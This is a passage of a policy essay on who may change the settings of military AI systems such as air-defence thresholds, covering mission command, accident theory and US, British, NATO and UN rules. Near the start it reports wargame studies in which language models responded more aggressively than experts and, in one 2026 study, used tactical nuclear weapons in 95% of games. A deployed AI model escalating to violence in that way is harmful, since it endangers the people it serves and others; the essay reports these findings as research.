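Later games have been more systematic. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) varied whether the aircraft an enemy shot down had a crew, and teams retaliated less when it had none. Uncrewed systems may therefore make some clashes less dangerous. The U-2 incident was so serious partly because Anderson died. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, ran the same fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national-security experts and with language models. The models' responses were broadly similar to the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly.

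In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. The simulation also included accidents that made an action more severe than the model had intended. The opponent saw the action but didn't know the intention behind it. Kennedy's advisers were in the same position after the U-2 was shot down over Cuba in 1962.

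Players in these later games mostly played national leaders or their advisers, so the games don't test whether a company commander whose radio has failed would strike across a border. A game could test this by giving some players working communication links and others broken ones, varying how much time they had, and recording whether they went beyond their orders.

### Disobedience, obedience and machines

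Authorised strikes, as well as unauthorised ones, can lead to escalation. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that ordinary conventional operations can threaten an enemy's nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response. For example, a unit that bombs a radar on its approved target list may unknowingly leave the enemy unable to detect a nuclear attack.

Any of three failures could land the same shell on the same hill, and the enemy would probably see no difference between them. If the brigade had forbidden fire across the border, the commander disobeyed, and better control of commanders might have prevented the shot. If the rules allowed the commander to hit the source of any jamming, the rules were at fault, and stricter obedience would have changed nothing. If an automatic system returned fire in a mode that the brigade had approved, the people who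 chose the mode and tested the system are responsible.

Disobedience and machine error can also combine. For example, the commander might switch the system to automatic mode without permission, and an hour later it might fire at a signal that no person would have attacked. A better machine might have prevented the disobedience from causing harm. The RAND game mainly concerned escalation by machines that players had deliberately allowed to act on their own, so it is weak evidence about disobedient officers.

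### The cost of waiting

A commander who waits for permission may lose the unit and, with it, the strategic aim. If the company on the border was guarding the only bridge, losing the company would be a political defeat as well as a military one. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired at the aircraft, although the US Navy's inquiry found that the rules allowed the captain to defend the ship. The Vincennes shot down an airliner in the same waters a year later. A policy that only discouraged or only encouraged firing would risk repeating one of these incidents.

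The objection is strongest for responses that stop the attack itself and weaker for those that go further. In another invented example, drones from across the border give the company a 30% chance of destruction. Shooting them down as they arrive cuts this to 15%, and shelling their launch site cuts it to 10%. If the company is worth 100, the first response saves 15 and the second saves 20, so a commander who thinks only of the company will shell the site. But suppose shelling also adds a 1% chance of a wider war, which the government counts as a loss of 5,000. That is an expected loss of 50, which makes shelling much worse overall than shooting down the drones.

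The two responses would be equally good if the added risk of war were 0.1%. A company commander cannot tell 0.1% from 1%, and a president may not be able to either. But the president may know that talks are under way, or that the launch site is next to a nuclear depot. The company does not need that information to shoot at the drones overhead. The launch site will often still be there when the radio works again, but the commander may not be able to wait if another wave of drones is launched from it every ten minutes.

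## Deciding in advance what subordinates may change

A commander who has lost radio contact can still act with authority if higher command granted it beforehand. In the air-defence officer's case, the brigade could decide before the operation who may change the threshold for labelling a track hostile, and what happens if nobody answers the radio.

### Approval, objection and limits

The brigade can insist on approving each change. The officer then asks for permission and leaves the threshold at 90 until the brigade agrees. No reply counts as a refusal, so the officer cannot change the settings while the radio is jammed.

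Another way is to let the officer announce a change and make it unless a superior objects within a fixed time. Silence then counts as approval, so an officer whose radio is jammed can change anything.

The brigade can also approve limits in advance, such as 70 to 90, within which the officer can move the threshold without asking or waiting for a reply. Outside those limits, the officer still needs approval.

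In an invented example, officers want to make 100 changes, of which 80 are sensible and 20 are mistakes. Each change is still useful after five minutes. The brigade has a 39% chance of reaching each case in that time, as in the first row of the queue model, and judges correctly every case it reaches. The limits cover 70 of the sensible changes and 8 of the mistakes.

| | Link working: sensible changes made | Link working: mistakes made | Link lost: sensible changes made | Link lost: mistakes made |
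|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each change | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action unless a superior objects | 80 | 12 | 80 | 20 |
| Free action within limits | 76 | 8 | 70 | 8 |

Limits also shorten the queue. Only 22 of the 100 changes now need the brigade's approval, which raises the chance of a timely answer to 59%. About 6 of the 10 sensible changes outside the limits therefore go ahead. The right to object is much less useful when time is short. If the unit can wait only one minute, an objection has about a 10% chance of arriving in time, and 18 of the 20 mistakes go through.

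Limits do well here because they separate sensible changes from mistakes fairly accurately. Less accurate limits might allow 15 of the 20 mistakes but only 40 of the 80 sensible changes. A brigade can draw accurate limits only for situations it has foreseen. It can also use different methods for different settings. A superior's right to object suits slow, reversible changes, such as a new search zone for tomorrow's patrol, because the superior has all night to use it.

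### The case for trusting the person on the spot

How wide the limits should be depends partly on junior leaders' judgement. General Charles Krulak, then head of the US Marine Corps, argued in *The Strategic Corporal* (1999) that small-unit leaders' decisions may determine the outcome of a whole operation. In his fictional example, Corporal Hernandez runs a checkpoint in a famine-struck African capital. Within about half an hour a crowd turns violent, an aid helicopter crashes nearby and gunmen drive up to the barricade.

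The rules of engagement class anyone with an automatic weapon as hostile, so Hernandez may shoot. He holds fire because a gunfight would probably kill civilians and endanger the relief effort. He warns a neighbouring unit that other gunmen are heading for the crash site, and reinforcements arrive with a local mediator who calms the crowd. His judgement keeps him from using all the force the rules allow. Krulak wanted to develop such judgement through character training, education and good examples. He also wanted to give Marines the "freedom to fail" and hold them strictly accountable.

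Krulak chose the ending, so the story illustrates his argument without testing it. Johnson doubts that recruitment and training will be enough once junior leaders also have to judge the reliability of AI predictions. A corporal can learn to read a crowd from experience, but an officer cannot learn from a single raid how many false alarms a threshold of 70 produces, and so needs test results as well as good judgement.

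Many readers drew the opposite lesson from Krulak. Franklin Annis, a US National Guard officer writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that forces outside the Marines came to see the strategic corporal as someone whose blunder could lose a war, and so supervised junior leaders more tightly. Annis relies on Colonel Thomas Feltey's study of four notorious crimes by US soldiers, and reports that only the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib had a significant strategic effect. But a study of four crimes can't show how much damage is done by honest mistakes, such as a badly chosen threshold.

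John Boyd, who devised the OODA loop, wanted headquarters to interfere less. His *Organic Design for Command and Control* (1987) cites the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran as an example of a rigid, top-down approach. He thought more sensors, computers and communications were the wrong remedy. He believed command should give clear direction, while control should assess what is happening without interfering. On that principle, the brigade could watch the officer's threshold on its own screen without changing it.

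In briefings that Air University published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd described the German army's idea of a mission as a contract. The subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent, and the superior lets the subordinate choose the method. A subordinate who thinks the mission is unworkable may challenge it before agreeing.

Boyd added the condition that superiors and subordinates must share an outlook. He quoted a German general who credited that shared outlook to officers' having had exactly the same training over long years of peace. Officers in a long war may not have had that training, and even well-trained ones may disagree about what a score of 78 means. Boyd also acknowledged that a contract between two people doesn't coordinate a larger group. Ten units could each have good reason to lower the threshold and together flood the brigade with false hostile tracks.

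### Generals with a live picture

Technology also lets superiors take decisions back from subordinates. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes senior officers who used drone video and digital networks to direct small actions from far away. One four-star general watched a compound for two hours, ordered a strike and chose the size of the bomb. In Iraq, four generals told one battalion commander where to position his units during a battle.

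The general who watched for two hours before the bombing had a reasonable case. He knew his own intent better than anyone and would have to answer for dead civilians, and the wait probably made the strike more careful. But watching for that long works only if the target stays put. An Air Force officer told Singer that information that could have saved lives sat in someone's email queue for six hours. Live video can also mislead. In Afghanistan in 2002, American commanders watched al-Qaeda fighters cross a mountain and mistook them for Americans because the plan had put Americans there.

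Interference from superiors can lead commanders to disobey. During the 1975 operation to rescue the crew of the American ship *Mayaguez*, the commander on the scene received so many instructions from Washington that he "just turned the radios off". These precedents involve older technology, and most are anecdotes from interviews, so they don't show how common such interference was.

AI could add to the temptation to intervene by giving generals a fuller picture. Matei and Reed (2025) acknowledge this risk in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*. They want detailed data to flow up the chain of command and short, relevant guidance to flow down, which relies on generals holding back despite the detail they receive. The danger of being found by the enemy may give them a stronger reason to hold back. CEPA, a think tank, notes that radio and network traffic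 is one of the main ways an enemy finds command posts, so generals who constantly direct their units also expose themselves.

### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents, showed why systems that are complex and tightly coupled seem to need both local and central control, even though the two can conflict. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, so the people closest to a fault need freedom to respond. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part quickly affects the next, so someone who can see the whole system has to coordinate the response.

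A network of air-defence units is such a system, because one unit's false label can reach its neighbours within seconds. The officer whose change caused the false label may not know this, and the brigade may not know how bad the raid looks from the officer's position. According to Johnson, Perrow rejected local control for such systems. But Johnson also expects centralising command over them to make accidents more likely.

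The brigade can safely allow the officer more freedom if tracks that score between 70 and 90 stay on the officer's own screen, where a mistake can't mislead the neighbours. But the neighbours would then get less warning of real drones.

Another partial answer comes from aircraft carriers, where flight operations are also complex and tightly coupled. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied these operations on US carriers in the 1980s and found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt them on seeing a danger. Under a similar rule, anyone in an air-defence crew could return the system to its cautious setting, but only the officer could loosen it. The analogy is imperfect, because a carrier can usually delay a landing, while an air-defence crew that holds its fire may be hit, as the USS Stark was.

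### Doctrine in the West and Svod in Russia

US Army doctrine, as Matei and Reed quote it, says that mission command "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The phrase "appropriate to the situation" leaves room for a superior to keep a decision. NATO's definition calls for "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that decentralised execution could mean very little, since subordinates carry out orders even in Russia's army, and that subordinates must also be free to decide.

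American practice has often fallen short of the doctrine. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, as saying that "we micromanage and overly specify everything the subordinate has to do". A brigade with that habit might set a range of 70 to 90 and still phone the officer about every change.

Russia starts from a more centralised style, sometimes called detailed command, in which superiors prescribe much more of what units do. In August 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced Svod, the system that gives front-line units a shared picture of the battle, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026). An earlier tactical system had reached production by 2018 but had unreliable data links and was vulnerable to electronic warfare. Russia now puts less effort into a single command system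 and more into software for particular jobs, such as Glaz/Groza, which has cut the time between detecting and hitting a target from hours to minutes.

Krulak wanted to train junior leaders to decide well, whereas Russia seems to be using its Svod software partly to make up for not having enough of them. According to a *Forbes* analysis cited by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, Svod is meant to compensate for rigid command and a shortage of experienced junior officers.

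Access to shared information does not give subordinates more authority, however. CSIS reports that Russian doctrine keeps formal responsibility for decisions with human commanders, but this doesn't establish which commanders may change Svod's settings. If the link fails, a company commander who has learned to wait for orders may still wait, even with better information. Superiors could even use the software to tighten their control. Since 2025 Russia has been collecting drone video and strike results linked to individual pilots, which helps to train AI models but could also let superiors watch their subordinates more closely.

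### Building intent into the software

Another proposal is to give the AI system the commander's preferences before it produces any options. Annett and Giordano, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), argue that a person who approves only the final strike acts too late, because by then the software may have positioned forces and ranked targets. They would translate the commander's intent into constraints that rule out options and weights that make some goals count more than others.

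They describe a system's activity as a spectrum, A(f), in which the frequency f is how fast things change. Intent, policy and other lasting matters have low frequencies, and quick reactions to local events have high ones. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum, as an equaliser does with sound, and the result, S(f), is what the system does. This is a concept without test results, and they do not say how to turn an order such as "keep the bridge open" into values of W.

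An invented example shows why that step is hard. A brigade wants to protect a convoy without wasting missiles. Plan A protects 90% of the trucks and uses 12 missiles, while plan B protects 80% and uses 4. The software scores each plan as the percentage protected minus w for each missile used. Plan A wins by 78 to 76 if w is 1, but plan B wins by 72 to 66 if w is 2. The brigade's goal doesn't determine w, so whoever sets it chooses the plan.

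Having to pick a number could at least expose the ambiguity before the battle, while the officer can still ask what the brigade meant. During the battle, the software could show that its advice changes when w passes 1.25 and leave the choice to the officer. A constraint, such as a ban on firing missiles within five kilometres of an airliner, would rule out some plans regardless of their scores.

Suppose the convoy gets through early. An officer following the intent would save the remaining missiles, but the software would keep recommending their use to guard an empty road until someone changed the weights. The proposal includes configuring constraints in "command authority" but doesn't specify which commander may revise them during a battle. In an earlier version, Annett and Giordano called for human checkpoints at escalation thresholds and for levels of autonomy that vary with mission and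 risk, but those measures don't settle who may change the weights either.

If only the brigade can revise the system's preferences, a unit that loses its link is left with outdated ones. If the officer can revise them, changing one number may alter every recommendation, which is a greater power than moving the threshold. A sensible division would leave the constraints to the brigade and let the officer adjust the weights within a stated range, or drop a goal that events have made obsolete. But that range is a set of pre-approved limits, so the brigade still has to decide how much freedom to give the officer.

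### Limits for the air-defence officer

The brigade's order to the air-defence officer could look like this. The figures are invented, and a real brigade would have to test its own.

| Question | Answer in the order |
|---|---|
| Which setting may move, and how far? | The threshold, from 90 down to 70; the officer still approves every shot |
| Against which objects? | Tracks below 1,000 metres, slower than 250 km/h and within 15 km |
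| When, and for how long? | When five or more unidentified tracks approach together; for 20 minutes, after which the threshold returns to 90 |
| Who is told? | The brigade and neighbouring units, at once or as soon as the link works |
| What cancels the permission? | An order from the brigade, or an airliner within 20 km |
| What always needs approval? | A threshold below 70, a longer period, other kinds of track, and automatic mode |

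In one example of a mass drone attack, 40 drones appear 15 kilometres away and will arrive in five minutes. The software labels 24 of them hostile at a threshold of 90, and 36 at a threshold of 70. The officer needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, so there is time for only 30. Lowering the threshold therefore adds six shots instead of twelve, and ten drones get through even if every shot hits.

Automatic mode would be faster, but it needs approval from a brigade that is probably dealing with the same raid. The brigade could authorise it in advance for tracks that score 90 or more. The system would then fire at 24 drones by itself, and the officer would have time to check the 12 that score between 70 and 90. Only four drones would get through, but nobody would check the 24 highest-scoring tracks, one of which could be a friendly drone.

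If the link to the brigade is lost, the officer can still lower the threshold, which is the main advantage of setting limits in advance. But if friendly drones turn for home five minutes into the raid, the brigade can't cancel the permission, and the looser setting may stay in force for another 15 minutes. If a second wave attacks after 25 minutes, the permission has expired and the officer can't ask for more time. A longer period would help with the second wave but prolong the danger to the friendly drones.

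Keeping the limits the same when the link fails avoids two problems. If the brigade widened them automatically, an officer who wanted more freedom would have a reason to turn off the radio, as the *Mayaguez* commander did. If it narrowed them, the enemy could weaken the defence by jamming the link.

An airliner at 10,000 metres is too high for the looser threshold to apply to it, but it still cancels the permission when it comes within 20 kilometres. At 800 km/h it may take three minutes to cross that area, so the brigade could lose the permission for most of a five-minute raid. An enemy could also time attacks to match the airline timetable. The brigade could fix this by counting only airliners below 3,000 metres.

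A small propeller airliner coming in to land is harder to protect. At 600 metres and 220 km/h, it fits the order's description of a drone. The permission lapses only if somebody recognises the aircraft, which may not happen if its transponder is broken or if flight data normally arrives over the lost link. A fixed no-fire zone along the approach to the runway would protect the airliner even if nobody recognised it, though drones could use the same route.

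### Permission and relabelled disobedience

A fall in the number of breaches doesn't show that limits are working. If the brigade let officers set the threshold anywhere they liked, no change to it would be unauthorised, but friendly drones would be in as much danger as before. The officers' account of Lavender points to the same problem, since pressure from superiors to lower a threshold doesn't make the names on a list more accurate.

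Limits do more than relabel disobedience if they change what officers do or what others know. In the example, engineers can test the setting of 70 beforehand, neighbours learn of the change, and the threshold returns to 90 after 20 minutes. An officer who secretly lowered the threshold would have provided none of these safeguards. The brigade also becomes responsible for harm its limits allow.

Limits can also reduce the temptation to exceed them. In the earlier model of waiting, a commander with no link lost 10 by waiting and expected a penalty of only 4 for acting alone. Suppose the limits allow the commander to lower the threshold to 70, and this secures 8 of those 10. Going down to 60 would gain only 2 more, which is less than the expected penalty, so the commander stops at 70. This works only if the limits cover most of what the unit needs. In the mass attack, where the officer needs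 automatic mode, the temptation remains strong.

A brigade may also keep widening its limits to match whatever officers already do. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook examined how two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Units had gradually adapted written procedures to their own work while assuming that others still followed them, a process Snook called "practical drift". If officers keep lowering the threshold to 65, the brigade should find out how many friendly drones score between 65 and 70 before it makes 65 the new limit.

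## Rules that require approval for changes to military AI

The brigade can let the air-defence officer lower the threshold to 70 only if it is authorised to allow that setting. That depends on rules made far above it, which determine who must approve a weapon before it enters service and again after a change. The most detailed public rules are American. They apply to current AI, but no public case shows how they would work against a tactical commander who changed a system without permission.

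### Which American text applies

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, deputy defence secretary Ashton Carter issued the first US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. The Pentagon replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, so the update was due by 3 September.

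It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the 2023 version on 13 August, three weeks before the update was due. The defence authorization act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but the notice need not be public. The 2023 version is the latest whose wording can be confirmed.

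### How the senior review works

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects each target or a specific group of targets, such as one flight of enemy aircraft. A general category such as "enemy tanks" would not be specific enough. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes follows the rules for autonomous weapons.

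Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon must pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, it needs approval from the Pentagon's head of policy, its head of research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking US military officer. Before fielding, it needs approval from the head of policy, the head of acquisition, and the vice chairman.

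At the second review, the officials verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it and that trained operators can understand its controls. They also check for a monitoring system that would detect changes in surroundings, data or use that could make the weapon fail. Finally, engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, so the directive treats quick changes as a safety feature as well as a risk.

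A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The difference must be large enough to take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval, but the directive sets no numerical threshold. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only at the request of the services, Special Operations Command or the defence agencies, so a battalion would have to send its question up through one of them.

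A modified weapon is compared with the version that officials approved, not with its most recent version. Suppose officials approved a weapon with a threshold of 90, and a unit lowers it by two points a week for ten weeks. Each change is trivial, but the weapon now operates at 70. The unit will notice the problem only if someone remembers the approved figure.

### Three changes to one weapon

In an invented example, the officials have approved a flying munition that hunts mobile radars in open desert, with its threshold set at 90. Engineers test it against 100 radars and 9,900 other vehicles and get the same results as in the earlier example of strict and loose settings. They then test some changes.

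| Version | Radars found | Other vehicles flagged | Precision | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | 60 | 20 | 75% | No |
| Threshold lowered to 88 | 62 | 23 | 73% | Probably not |
| Threshold lowered to 70 | 90 | 198 | 31% | Arguable |
| Model retrained on newer pictures of the same radars | 64 | 19 | 77% | Probably not |
| Pickup trucks added as targets | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested | Unknown | Yes |

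The directive does not define "algorithm", so it is unclear whether a threshold is part of one. A commander could argue that lowering the threshold to 70 leaves the algorithm unchanged, even though the munition would then flag ten times as many wrong vehicles. The retraining may alter millions of numbers inside the model but hardly changes the results. If approval depended on the number of changes to the software, the Pentagon would have to review the harmless retraining but not the dangerous threshold change. It makes more sense to base approval on how much the weapon's behaviour changes.

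But nobody knows how a retrained model behaves until someone tests it. After a weapon's initial operational testing, the directive requires appropriate testing of any further change to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features, whether or not the change needs senior review. A retrained model should therefore go to the testers first, and their results would help show whether it also needs senior review.

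The new target class is the easiest case because the directive's test explicitly includes target sets. A slightly newer model of the same radar would probably fall within the original approval, but pickup trucks would not. A unit can also go beyond an approval without changing the software, for example by sending the munition over a city instead of a desert.

A unit could build an autonomous weapon from parts that never needed senior review. For example, if an operator approves every shot from a launcher with no automatic mode, a sergeant could write a script that sends each "hostile" label straight to the launcher without waiting for approval. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon made by modifying a non-autonomous one needs its own senior review, but an exemption may apply if the crew is defending a base against drones.

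### What the review leaves out

The air-defence officer's system fits one of the exemptions well. An autonomous weapon needs no senior review if operators supervise it and use it against equipment rather than people, to defend a staffed installation or crewed vehicle from a time-critical or saturation attack. A drone raid on a base is such an attack, so the officer could lower the threshold to 70 or switch to automatic mode without triggering a senior review.

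The exemption is reasonable because three officials in Washington cannot consider a request while a missile is on its way. But it covers the conditions in which Johnson expects officers to act alone. Exempt systems can also endanger friendly forces. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were supervised defences against incoming missiles.

An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's other requirements for testing, training and legal review. The heads of the combatant commands, who run US operations around the world, must use it consistently with its design and testing, and an untested threshold is hard to reconcile with that requirement. They must also prevent anyone from using or modifying it outside the exemptions without specific approval. These officers are several levels above a battalion, so their duties restrict a particular setting only if someone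 turns them into an order about it.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover decision-support software. A staff could lower the threshold in a program that nominates targets without needing approval under the directive, even though the change might add hundreds of names or buildings to a strike list. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. A cyber operation against an enemy jammer would need approval under other rules, many of them classified.

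The directive requires weapons with AI to go through rigorous developmental and operational testing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI, but this criticism is correct only for AI outside weapons.

CSIS proposes closing the gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. This would bring many consequential changes under review, but it could also send the Pentagon many small updates. If the three officials received more requests than they could study, they would have to choose between long delays and cursory approval, as the brigade's overloaded officer did. A narrower rule could cover only changes to who or what the software may nominate and the confidence level required for a nomination. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons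 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also prefers updating the definitions to replacing them.

### A clause about suppliers

NSPM-11's rule on unapproved changes to AI concerns outsiders. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system that US personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the federal government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a temporary waiver.

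A dispute with a supplier helps explain this focus. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* recounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had earlier found a parallel designation unconstitutional, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In this case the government was concerned that a company might change or withdraw a model that soldiers were using.

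The clause restricts companies and adversaries, so it does not stop a battalion from changing its own system. It may still affect changes that a unit asks a contractor to make. If a battalion commander had a contractor's engineer retrain a model at the front, the commander, who works for the federal government, could argue that the government knew and approved. The White House does not specify which officials may give that approval. A contract that named the approving office would settle the question, and would cover many unit-level requests for new models or code, since units often depend on suppliers for both.

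The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* connects this duty to Americans' privacy and civil liberties, not to weapon settings. Two other provisions could matter more. The updated directive must ensure that AI systems respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". This could lead to a rule on who may change a setting, or only to one that stops suppliers from overruling commanders. Officials also had 90 days to write a policy for AI in national security systems generally, which could cover decision support. A classified annex was due at the same time, so some of the rules may be secret.

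### When AI writes the change

The Pentagon's newest software rules cover more systems than its weapons directive. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction in force since 8 September, applies to nearly all the department's software outside early research, from code embedded in equipment to tools that staff can build with little or no programming, so it covers decision-support systems.

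Under the instruction, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and remain fully accountable for it. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to mean that staff could be held responsible if things go wrong.

Whether this approval rule applies depends on who wrote the change, not on what the change does. The rule does not apply if the air-defence officer lowers the threshold by hand, but if an approved coding assistant writes a script that lowers it whenever five drones appear together, a person must review the script. The rule does not specify the reviewer's rank or require a second person, so the officer who asked for the script could also approve it, unless the officer's service adds such a requirement.

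Software teams must also record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Read literally, this rule covers the assistant that wrote the script, but not necessarily the model that labels the drones. The services must also set performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, check them before deployment and monitor them during use. This requirement is more relevant to the officer's case, because if a threshold of 70 produced ten times as many false alarms, monitoring should detect the increase, though perhaps only after the raid.

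The instruction also requires inventories of commercial software to connect to monitoring systems that can find unauthorised software. This could expose some of the "shadow" adoption that Kreps described, but probably not an open-source model on a laptop that never joins a military network.

Other provisions favour local decisions. A Department of War instruction tells components to delegate decisions to the "lowest practical level" and check the results with automated evidence. The instruction concerns software development, but a battalion with its own programmers could cite it to defend changing a tool without approval. Components can also request exceptions to the instruction.

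### Waivers and the defence bill

The 2023 directive allows the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, at the request of the vice chairman or one of the three civilian reviewers. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 may allow broader waivers. It set up a board to remove barriers to military AI, with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy, so in principle the board could waive its testing rules as well as its senior review. The board could not release US forces from the law of war. The strategy does not let battalion commanders waive requirements themselves, but if the board waives testing rules, they may receive systems whose settings have had less testing.

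Leaders can also weaken a rule by discouraging refusals. Vincent reported that the November version of Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Hegseth wrote that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". The memorandum does not cover changes to AI, but it shows how such pressure could work.

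Recording delays has some merit, because a base left undefended while officials deliberate is also at risk. But an official who refuses a request must file a report, while one who approves it may have nothing to explain unless there is an accident. This gives unsure officials a reason to approve. Recording the risks of acting as well as the risks of waiting would remove much of this bias.

Congress could write some requirements into law so that the Pentagon could not waive them internally. According to NOTUS, the Senate version of the 2027 defence authorization bill would require human judgement in planning attacks and make some of the directive's testing rules law. The order to update the directive had made Democrats in Congress fear that the administration wanted to weaken safety protocols and human input. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June 2026,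 and its requirements would bind the Pentagon only if they stayed in the final text and became law.

Even then, the effect on an officer in contact with the enemy would depend on the wording. A duty to test new models would mostly bind developers, while a duty to use human judgement in planning attacks could apply to the officer. But a 20-second look at a list might satisfy that second duty unless the law or the rules that implement it define what judgement requires.

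### British policy and NATO's principles

Britain covers AI in weapons and decision support in one policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry and the armed forces, so it covers programs that only recommend targets. The ministry and the armed forces must follow its directive part, though it is not an act of Parliament.

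Under JSP 936, the main defence organisations have senior officers for responsible AI, and the projects with the greatest ethical risks go to top officials or ministers. The policy covers a system's whole life, including changes after it enters service, so it covers the retraining of decision-support systems more clearly than the American directive does. But it mainly addresses those who commission, build and manage AI, so a British air-defence officer would probably have to check the system's operating instructions or the unit's orders to find out whether 70 was allowed.

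In 2021 NATO allies adopted six principles for military AI, including accountability, traceability and "governability", which covers the ability to detect unintended effects and switch a system off. The principles are political commitments, and each government decides how to apply them. They do not establish whether a battery commander needs permission to change an AI system's threshold.

NATO has more control over systems it owns. Its operational command acquired a version of Maven in 2025, and the alliance can set conditions for the staff who use it. A national unit that receives targets from that system may still apply its own settings afterwards.

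### Legal review and the UN talks

More than 170 states, including Britain but not the United States, are parties to Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty creates no body to check these legal reviews, and states seldom publish them.

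Article 36 does not mention modifications. In a non-binding 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states to review an existing weapon again if they modify it in a way that alters its function. The Department of Defense's directive explicitly requires legal reviews when the services modify autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

The radar-hunting munition shows why a small modification can matter legally. Lawyers might accept its 75% precision at a threshold of 90 in empty desert. But they could not assume from that review alone that a threshold of 70, where precision is 31%, was also lawful, especially near a road. If they review a range of settings and state where each may be used, a commander can later choose among them without a new review.

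Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software needs an Article 36 review. One argument against requiring a review is that the software does not itself strike anything. Klaudia Klonowska argued in 2022 that such systems can fall within the article because they shape decisions about attacks. On that view, a substantial change to how the software nominates targets could require a legal review even if no weapon had changed.

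Article 57 of the same protocol applies more directly to the officer. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. US forces also accept a duty to take feasible precautions. This duty does not require the officer to get permission for a new threshold, but it applies to the shots that follow. An officer who knows that the looser setting produces many more false alarms may have to check each label more carefully, and approval from the brigade would not remove that duty.

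Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed autonomous weapons for years without producing a treaty. In 2023, a group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operations. A unit may be able to change some of these limits, but the group's report is not binding and does not specify who has authority over them. The group's latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block agreement, and any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

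In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which extended its discussion of military AI beyond weapons and so covers decision support. Such resolutions are recommendations, and this one creates no approval procedure for commanders to follow.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach a change by a unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon and US forces | Yes for weapons, but a senior review only if the change goes beyond an approval or exemption |
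| NSPM-11's clause on modification | US agencies, and suppliers through contracts | Only if a supplier makes the change |
| Software instruction | The Pentagon and US forces | Yes for AI-written changes to critical functions; its approval rule misses settings changed by hand |
| Senate version of the 2027 defence bill | Nobody unless enacted | Depends on the final text |
| JSP 936 | Britain's defence ministry and forces | Yes in principle, through more detailed instructions |
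| NATO's AI principles | Nobody legally | Only through national or NATO orders |
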